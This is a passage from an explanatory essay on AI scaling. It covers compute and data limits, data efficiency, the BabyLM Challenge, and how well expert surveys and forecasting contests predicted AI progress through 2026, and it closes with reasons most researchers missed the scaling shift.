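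In May 2026, Epoch AI made a stronger version of Carey's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than the industry's. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

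That is already about 1% of world output. If spending doubled every year and the economy grew at its usual rate, the share would pass half within six or seven years, which is impossible unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI does not expect a sudden stop, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

### More from each calculation

Laboratories had followed Pesenti's advice to get more out of their compute. OpenAI reported in 2020 that reaching AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, although their range ran from 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Together with the fivefold growth in compute, that gives

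5 × 2.8 ≈ 14

Counting algorithmic gains, training compute therefore grew more than tenfold a year, while the cost of a run rose only 3.5-fold a year. OpenAI's figure for 2012 to 2018 leaves out those gains, so the two compute growth rates are not directly comparable, but the calculation shows how progress could stay fast after the 2018 trend no longer held.

The savings also reached users. According to Epoch AI, the price of output of the same quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, expected the same process to spread older capabilities quickly even as the newest models became too expensive for most companies.

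These efficiency gains did not require less data, and Chinchilla's came from using more of it. Laboratories used the savings to train more capable models, so efficiency and scaling grew together. Pesenti, Lohn and Musser had expected efficiency to replace scaling.

The case for spending more on pretraining also became less clear. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, laboratories spent heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long run. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

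### One internet

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, by then running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS), "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," according to the news report that Low (2024) reposted. He called data the fossil fuel of AI because there is only one internet. He thought existing data could still take AI further, but that pretraining as the field knew it would end. *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* (McKay) reports that he expected later systems to reason and to act more independently, which would make them less predictable.

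Skeptics took notice because Sutskever had done as much as anyone to establish scaling. Two months later, Gary Marcus collected similar remarks in an opinion piece for Fortune (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen had said models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Marcus also thought Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was repeating points Marcus had made in 2022.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of the supply of text. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by the mid-2020s. In 2024 they revised their estimate to about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected laboratories to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The estimate rose mainly because researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific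 papers, and that models could learn from the same text more than once.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If compute grows fivefold a year, and text should grow as its square root, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, training sets grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The stock is 20 times Llama 3's training set, so it lasts for

ln 20 / ln 2.24 ≈ 3.7 years

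which means until about 2028. Ten times as much text would delay the date by less than three years. Unlike Carey's ceiling, this one does not rise with success, because a better model does not cause people to have written more in the past.

Running out of new text would probably have only a small effect on a model's loss. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for too little text is 410.7 / n^0.28, where n is the number of training tokens. This is about 0.08 nats at 15 trillion tokens and 0.04 at 300 trillion. If the formula still held so far beyond the experiments behind it, unlimited new text of the same kind could lower the loss by only another 0.04 nats. The more serious effect would be missing whatever rare knowledge and skills that text contained.

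### Substitutes for new text

The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models on limited data and found that up to four passes through the same text were nearly as good as new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. Four passes amount to four times the data, or about 1.7 years of growth at the rate above.

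Another response is to have models write the text. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a small programming model, on 7 billion tokens, about a fortieth of what GPT-3 had used. It solved about half the problems in a standard test of short programs. This is weaker evidence for data efficiency than it appears, because GPT-3.5, which was trained on far more text, had written part of the material in the style of textbooks and exercises. By the earlier calculation, N should include GPT-3.5's training data as well.

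Models deteriorate when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that rare material disappears first. In later experiments, keeping the original human text in the mixture largely prevented the deterioration, so synthetic text works better as an addition than as a replacement.

The reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models also reduces the need for new text, because a model can learn from its own successful attempts at a problem even if nobody has written a solution. These models use more compute for each answer, which moves part of the cost from training the model to running it.

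These substitutes have worked well so far. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Progress therefore sped up around the time of Sutskever's warning. The slower rate for ordinary models fits his view that pretraining alone would not be enough, but it does not suggest that AI had reached a ceiling.

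### Early, or wrong?

Sutskever went further in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, now with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He argued that models generalize far worse than people, contrasting them with a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. LeCun had used nearly the same example in 2018. When listeners took Sutskever to mean that progress would stall, he replied that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing.

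The data-efficiency thesis was wrong about when scaling would stall, though there are reasons to think it was only early. Human text is finite, the cost of compute cannot rise threefold a year forever, and one of the leading advocates of scaling now complains about how much practice machines need. But every exponential trend ends, so anyone who predicts an end without a date can always claim to have been early. The forecasts of the late 2010s did have dates, at least roughly. Pesenti thought the field had already hit the wall in many ways, and Greco and colleagues reported in 2019 that improvements were flattening fast. GPT-3 appeared the following year.

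The remedies also differed from those the thesis recommended. When new text ran short, laboratories reused existing text, generated more, or had models practice on millions of problems, all of which take more compute. Progress continued past 2024 without anyone having to build in causal models or a grasp of physics. Lake's narrower complaint of 2016, that people learn much more from each experience than machines do, may turn out to have been early rather than wrong.

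### A child's worth of words

That gap remains very large. If a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, they have heard between 24 and 84 million by age twelve. Llama 3's training text contains about 11 trillion words, at least 130,000 times as many, and Irie and Lake put the ratio for the best models closer to a million.

Since 2023, a group of linguists and computer scientists has run the BabyLM Challenge to test how well a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Teams may train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and much of the text is transcribed speech or simple writing. In the first contest, the best entries used a modified version of BERT. They beat models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests, which focus on grammar and sentence understanding. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text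 from easy to hard, but this mostly did not help.

In 2024 the winning model was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. In the category that added images, no entry beat the organizers' baseline. The organizers found that entries using more compute scored higher on average, even though all entries had the same limit on text. The Atari agents of the same period had likewise learned more from a fixed amount of play by reusing it heavily.

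BabyLM is good evidence that a network can learn English grammar from far less text than the whole web, but it is weak evidence about general ability, because most of what people want from a language model is knowledge and skill that 100 million words of simple text do not contain. A twelve-year-old cannot prepare a tax return or prove a theorem either, and will need many more years of reading and practice to learn how. The contest does not test whether its methods would make learning this further knowledge and skill more efficient.

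### New companies and what would prove them right

Investors have begun to back the alternative. François Chollet and Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, started Ndea in January 2025 to combine deep learning with a search for programs, aiming for a system that learns as efficiently as people. Flapping Airplanes launched in January 2026 with $180 million to find ways to train large models on much less data. Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than two days. A small chance of success could justify such a bet, so the funding is weak evidence of how likely these methods are to work.

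Learning curves would be better evidence. A company with a promising method could train a model that uses it and an ordinary Transformer on several amounts of text, from 100 million words to at least a trillion, and publish both curves. The method would matter for the most capable models only if it still outperformed the ordinary Transformer on the largest amount of text.

The company would also have to count all the data, including the data used to train any model that wrote, selected or graded its training text. The most convincing result would be a general model that matched the best models of its day on new problems after training on a hundredth of the text, with no help from a larger model. Outsiders would need to be able to check the training data, which few companies now disclose.

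Data efficiency could produce the next advance without making training sets or budgets smaller, so falling budgets would be a poor sign to look for. When algorithms became more efficient, laboratories bought more compute, and they would probably respond the same way to a method that learned more from each word. The effect should be easiest to see where money cannot quickly buy more examples, as with the rare diseases Andrew Ng had in mind in 2018. If a model could learn to recognize a new disease from five scans as reliably as today's models do from thousands, that would be an early sign that the thesis was right about more than the cost of labels.

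## What surveys and forecasting contests predicted

Pesenti's claim about a wall and the flattening that Greco and colleagues reported were the opinions of a few people, and critics may remember such forecasts mainly because they failed. Surveys and forecasting contests give a fairer picture of what the field expected, because they record many people's answers to the same questions before the outcome is known.

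### An even chance by about 2060

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of everyone who had a paper at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied. They estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061. Senior and much-cited researchers gave roughly the same dates as everyone else, but people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in 74.

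The date depends on how the question was worded. Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is logically almost the same question, and the date for a 50% chance moved out to 122 years. Levermore quotes another example from the survey's organisers. People asked for the year by which the chance would be 50% typically said 40 years from then, but people asked for the chance within 40 years typically said 30%.

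In 2018 Martin Ford asked the people he interviewed when they thought there would be a 50% chance that human-level AI existed. Eighteen of the 23 answered. Their guesses ran from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099, so these established leaders were, if anything, more cautious than ordinary conference authors.

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues describe a second large survey, conducted mostly in September and October 2019. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and could use the forecasts of 296. These respondents gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 when the 2016 answers were recalculated by the same method. But the new definition was easier to meet, because machines only had to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.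 Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 to forecast again under the old definition. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

GPT-2 and BERT had both come out by the time of this survey, eight months before OpenAI published GPT-3, and respondents had noticed them, or at least something like them. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, 25 years sooner than in the 2016 survey, but their date for general ability had not changed.

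### Scoring the 2016 milestones

It is too early to score a forecast for 2060, but Grace and colleagues also asked when 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems, would be feasible. At least 24 people answered for each. In February 2023, Levermore judged that 10 of the milestones had been reached, and estimated from the stated probabilities that the researchers had expected about nine by then.

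He summed up the forecasts with a Brier score, which is the average over all the milestones of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times closer. On this evidence they had judged the overall speed of progress about right.

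They were much worse at judging where it would happen. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each of them a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21:

(10 × 0.69² + 22 × 0.31²) / 32 ≈ 0.21

The researchers had some idea of the order, since shuffling their dates among the milestones raised the score to 0.31. But they had given at least even odds to eight milestones, and only four of those had happened. The other four were beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Six milestones they had typically placed ten years away had already arrived, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions.

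Up to early 2023, experts had underestimated progress in text and code and overestimated it in games and robots. The two errors nearly cancelled, so it is hard to say that experts simply expected progress to be too slow. Levermore's scoring is rough, since he counted only public results, rounded the probabilities to the nearest lower figure that respondents had given, and thought the true number of milestones met could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The list of milestones also reflects what the survey's designers could imagine in 2016. Each milestone is a separate skill, and none is about a single system having a dozen of them at once.

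### The same milestones in 2026

Several of the milestones came directly from Lake and colleagues' criticism of neural networks. Respondents estimated when a program would beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as a person does, and when one would learn Atari games as fast as a human novice. Their answers therefore show when they expected programs to become data-efficient.

| Milestone | Even odds by (2016 survey) | Levermore, February 2023 | Late 2026 |
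|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met | Not reliably |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 | Not met | Not shown |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Met | Met |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Not met | Met |
| Play any computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 2028 | Not met | Partly |
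| Beat the best Go players with a human's amount of practice | 2034 | Not met | Not shown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Not met | Almost certainly met |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Not met | Largely met |

The researchers expected machines to learn Atari games in 20 minutes about 36 years before they could do publishable mathematics, but the mathematics came first. Models that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture should have little trouble with the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Read strictly, the theorem milestone also requires the machine to think of the theorems, but people had posed the conjectures that OpenAI's models settled.

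The Python milestone took even less time. *Language models surprised us*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, dates it to 2021 and counts GPT-4 as having met the essay milestone.

Forecasts about game playing are harder to score. Atari agents still get about two hours of practice per game, not 20 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's success with the small ARC-AGI-3 games does not settle the broader milestone, which covers any game, including difficult ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an AI without special training about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year.

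These results shift the balance that Levermore found. The laundry milestone is more than four years overdue, but the two mathematical milestones came 24 and 33 years earlier than forecast, so the survey's largest errors are now underestimates of progress.

AI Impacts, the project behind the 2016 survey, asked experts again in mid-2022, and according to Planned Obsolescence, their forecasts were worse this time. The experts thought AI was still years away from writing a good history essay or giving good answers to easily researched questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

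### Two exams

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than survey answers that name a year, because a survey can be vague about what counts as success. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. He offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

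One test was MMLU, the 57-subject exam on which GPT-3 had scored 44%. Another was MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems that Steinhardt had helped to create. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters had predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the best system scored 68%. They had predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the best system scored 50.3%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters also somewhat underestimated progress in recognising actions in videos, and overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

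The MATH result depended on a single paper that Google posted within a day of the deadline. If Google had waited until July, the contest would have scored the forecasters against the previous published record of 6.9%, and they would have looked slightly optimistic. But the timing only partly excuses them. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

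Steinhardt believed that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He had found the Hypermind forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, and his students considered him more optimistic than the typical researcher. At least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A reader of his post suggested that checking how quickly scores had risen on other new tests might have helped. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score had risen from 7% to 49% within a year.

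### Was scale enough for mathematics?

The forecasters had some reason for caution. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) had argued that larger models would not solve the benchmark. In its tests, GPT-2 and GPT-3 models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A computer science student who disliked mathematics scored 40% on a sample of 20 problems, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%.

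They estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Their own figures show where this comes from. The score rose from 5.4% for a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% for one with 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. Going from 6.9% to 40% at that rate takes

33.1 / 1.28 ≈ 26 further tenfold increases

and 1.5 billion multiplied by 10²⁶ is about 10³⁵. GPT-3 has fewer than 10¹² parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that strong results would probably need "new algorithmic advancements".

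*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), by Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google, makes it possible to check this. They built their system, Minerva, by taking PaLM, a general language model that Google had trained in three sizes, and training each size further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. They showed the model four worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. They had the largest model attempt each problem 64 times and the others 256 times, then took the most common answer. Voting helps because correct attempts agree, while wrong ones usually end in many different answers.

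| Parameters | PaLM (%) | After training on mathematical text (%) | With voting as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

The first column supports Hendrycks and colleagues, because making a general model bigger raised its score on this test very little. Their trend gives about 10% for the largest PaLM, which had 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and PaLM scored 8.8%.

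Their remedy fits the evidence less well. Most of the improvement came from more data of the right kind and more computation per question. Minerva had no built-in algebra, calculator or new type of network. Writing out the steps first was a change of method, and its success was surprising because Hendrycks and colleagues had found in 2021 that it lowered their models' accuracy. Size also mattered much more once the model had learned from mathematical text. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters added 2.9 points to PaLM's score and 13.5 to Minerva's. "Scale alone will not suffice" was therefore right about parameters but misleading about data and compute.

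The Hypermind forecasters had expected a best score of 52% on the MATH dataset by mid-2025, which Steinhardt found hard to believe at the time. Barnett (2021), in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a similar question about the best score by the end of 2024, which turned out to be 94.8%.

Forecasters did better in the contest's second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the predictions that he and others had made in mid-2022, after Minerva's release. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low, expecting only about 72.5% on MMLU. Steinhardt noted that he had extrapolated the gains from larger models but forgotten that laboratories would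 also train them on more data.

### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the participants were 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events of all kinds, and 89 specialists in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. From June to October they worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts.

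The superforecasters' median estimate for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million of compute. GPT-4 passed that within five months of the tournament's end, even on the lower estimates of its cost. For 2030, according to Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters and experts expected the largest run to cost between $100 million and $180 million. xAI's Grok 4 cost well over twice the upper figure, five years early. The experts started with much higher numbers and lowered them during the discussions, which made their forecasts on this question less accurate.

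Hadshar reports that many participants estimated the current cost and added a modest multiple, and that some started from outdated prices. Some teams argued that language models would run short of data, which would lead to smaller models. This repeated the data-efficiency thesis three years after GPT-2. Extending OpenAI's 2018 compute trend had produced absurdly high costs, while the tournament's participants forecast costs that were too low.

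By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
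| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

General caution about technology does not explain these numbers, because the same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and far too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. Many of the questions were easy for that program because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

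The accuracy of a forecast that extends a trend depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. Hendrycks and colleagues also extended a trend, and arrived at a figure of 10³⁵ parameters. Still, the tournament suggests that forecasters who expected AI to depart from its recent path needed a much better reason than most of them had.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

After ChatGPT, surveyed researchers expected human-level AI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was 2047, compared with 2061 before. The review leaves open whether researchers had learned from events. People have long tended to put such AI 15 to 25 years away, and 2047 was 24 years away at the time.

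Forecasts for a single year are a better test. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest project collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
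| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

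These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, though they benefited from OpenAI's o3, which raised the FrontierMath record to 24% around the time of the survey. The forecasters were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and almost exact on the others. They were not a representative sample. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated revenue by nearly half. Epoch AI found that many had assumed it would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold.

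A broader panel remains more cautious about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The median expert put an 80% chance on artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it by 2050, while the superforecasters said 2047. The survey used a demanding definition, which required AI to beat a strong professional at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost.

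The panel also forecast how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project has both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the measurable parts of the scenario advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace that year. For example, the scenario forecast a SWE-bench score of 85% for mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

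AI then progressed faster than the AI Futures Project's revised forecasts. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the project's dates slightly earlier again.

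The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Until then, the most optimistic member of the group had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. They revised their forecast because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the original scenario. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so a forecast based on the middle of that range could change again.

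People who follow AI closely have therefore corrected much of the error of 2021, at least for next year's scores on existing tests, where they now err in both directions. The error persists in a milder form elsewhere. Generalist forecasters have continued to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks, and even optimists underestimated the money involved. On the surveys' original question, a large panel predicts 2050, while a small group of specialists expects most of the decisive steps by the end of next year, a forecast that can soon be checked. The two groups use different definitions, but not different enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

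## Why most researchers missed the shift and a few did not

Researchers had less excuse for missing the shift than the forecasters of 2021, who could say they were judging machine learning from outside. By the end of 2017, Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu had published learning curves that showed no sign of levelling off, and most of the field already used neural networks. But most researchers missed how much they could gain by making the same networks larger and training them on more data. There are several explanations, and each fits some doubters much better than others.

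### Attachment to built-in knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, published a month after GPT-2, Sutton (2019) described a pattern he saw in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, and they enjoy it, but the gains level off, and somebody eventually overtakes them with a general method that uses far more computation. In the 1970s, for example, some entrants in a US government speech recognition competition built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants whose statistical programs relied less on such knowledge and used more computation.

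Sutton partly blamed researchers' attachment to their own ideas, but he also gave the more forgiving explanation that they plan as if computing power were constant, when it grows enormously over a period slightly longer than a typical project. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows almost threefold during a three-year project and 32-fold over a decade. A student who has to finish a thesis can sensibly choose the method that works best today.

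This explains the work on written characters well, where built-in knowledge of pen strokes gave an early lead. It fits less well with the views of Jerome Pesenti of Facebook, who accepted that scaling worked and doubted only that anyone could pay for it. It also fits less well with those of LeCun and Bengio, who had spent their careers replacing hand-coded knowledge with learning and still thought something important was missing.

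The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week. His essay *A Better Lesson* argued that human insight had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. Convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, assume that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and learning this from data would take vastly more computation. People also choose the network's design, training procedure and data. Brooks added that a person needs only a handful of examples to learn something, that only very large companies could afford the computation, and that chips were improving more slowly. He had just attended a workshop on deep learning at the US National Academy of Sciences, where he found that building structure into networks was much more popular than Sutton's view.

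Brooks was right that design still mattered. Gwern Branwen, who wrote the 2020 essay on GPT-3, predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that design differences would stop mattering at scale, so that very simple networks might do without the Transformer's attention mechanism. In a later note he concedes that such networks have remained inferior and that practitioners do not use them. Hoffmann's finding about how much text to use per parameter was another valuable human insight. But such insights concern how to use computation well, not how characters or sentences work, so most of Sutton's argument still holds. Brooks also thought it unsustainable to develop AI that only large companies could afford, but large companies have sustained it for seven years.

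Sutton's rule did not let him predict what would happen next, either. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he admitted that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him. "Language seemed different," he said. He is not sure that language models are an example of his lesson. They use huge amounts of computation, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On that reading, the lesson holds whether or not language models keep winning. It is good advice about which kind of method to favour, but nobody could have used it to predict GPT-3.

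### What small experiments showed

Researchers could also have reached the wrong conclusion from honest measurements. With little data and a slow computer, methods with built-in knowledge work best, and more general methods may overtake them only at a scale nobody can afford yet. Gwern Branwen calls this an "epistemic trap" in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. The most general methods do worst early on, so they attract little money, and nobody runs the many failed experiments needed to learn how to make them work.

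In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers should start to show intelligence any day, since by one estimate they ought to be nearing the human level. They did not, and he concluded that the field was missing "something very fundamental". In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen answers that nobody was trying. No owner would have lent a supercomputer for years to people tinkering with neural networks, so the lack of results was not evidence about what the machines could do.

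The Omniglot results fit this account, and so does the forecast that Hendrycks and his colleagues made from general models' early scores on the MATH problems. But the account fits 1999 better than 2018, because by 2018 the Baidu team had shown how to avoid the trap. Branwen asks which graph he should have believed in the earlier decades and cannot remember one for neural networks, but there was one in 2018 and few people acted on it.

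He also claims that history could not have gone differently, and that even an earlier invention of backpropagation would have changed little because computers were too slow. Nobody can test that, but Peter Norvig, a longtime research director at Google, gives it some support. Norvig recalled that Hinton had been trying the same thing for 30 years before the ImageNet result. Norvig thought that computing power made the biggest difference.

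### Comparing machines with people

Lake, LeCun and Chollet all compared machines with people and correctly found that machines needed far more data. This was a poor basis for a forecast, for a reason Sutton mentioned to Patel in passing. Every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas engineers can train a digital system once and copy it, so all its users benefit from the same training data. The comparison has been most useful as a guide in robotics, where machines have to gather much of their data in real time.

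People were a more useful yardstick for a network's size than for its data efficiency. GPT-1, released in 2018, had nearly a million times fewer parameters than the brain has connections, by Hinton's figure. The ratio is rough, because a parameter is not the same as a connection between brain cells. But anyone who noticed that a network needed far more examples than a person could also have noticed that it was far smaller than a brain, and asked which of the two gaps money could close. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared machines with brains by computing power, and estimated that a machine costing about $1,000 would match a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and a person in the 2020s.

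### Money, hardware and novelty

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were lucky in this way because graphics processors, which manufacturers developed for video games, turned out to suit the arithmetic of deep learning. The Transformer suited these processors better than recurrent networks did, though Branwen thinks recurrent networks would probably have worked too, but would have cost more money.

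Hooker's argument is a good reason not to treat scaling's success as proof that every rival was worse. It is a weaker defence of symbolic program search, because that approach runs well on ordinary processors. Most entrants in Chollet's contest used it for years without coming close to solving his puzzles.

Money also determined who could run large experiments. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified those that used the most computation for their time. University laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while teams from industry alone built 81% in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the change partly to universities having less money and seldom employing the engineers who keep large clusters running. They add that academics look for new scientific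 insight, which small improvements in a well-explored area seldom provide. Scaling would therefore have been unattractive even to a professor who could afford it.

Academic interest in language models followed access to them. Google made BERT freely available in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS conference papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

Google, Facebook and Baidu all had the money in 2018, and companies were already training most of the largest models, so budgets cannot explain why OpenAI moved before them. Budgets better explain how rankings from small experiments became common opinion, since many of the people writing papers could test methods only at small scale. A 2026 article on Econlib, an economics site, suggests that doubters may have misjudged the money more than the technology, as Niels Bohr did when he said that an atomic bomb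 would require turning the whole country into a factory.

Critics of deep learning had the opposite complaint. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed the topics of AI papers in a large open archive and found that their diversity had stopped growing. Research involving companies covered fewer topics, had more influence, and concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation. Both sides had reason to feel neglected in 2019, because almost everyone was working on deep learning but almost nobody was willing to build very large models.

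### Two lessons from one history

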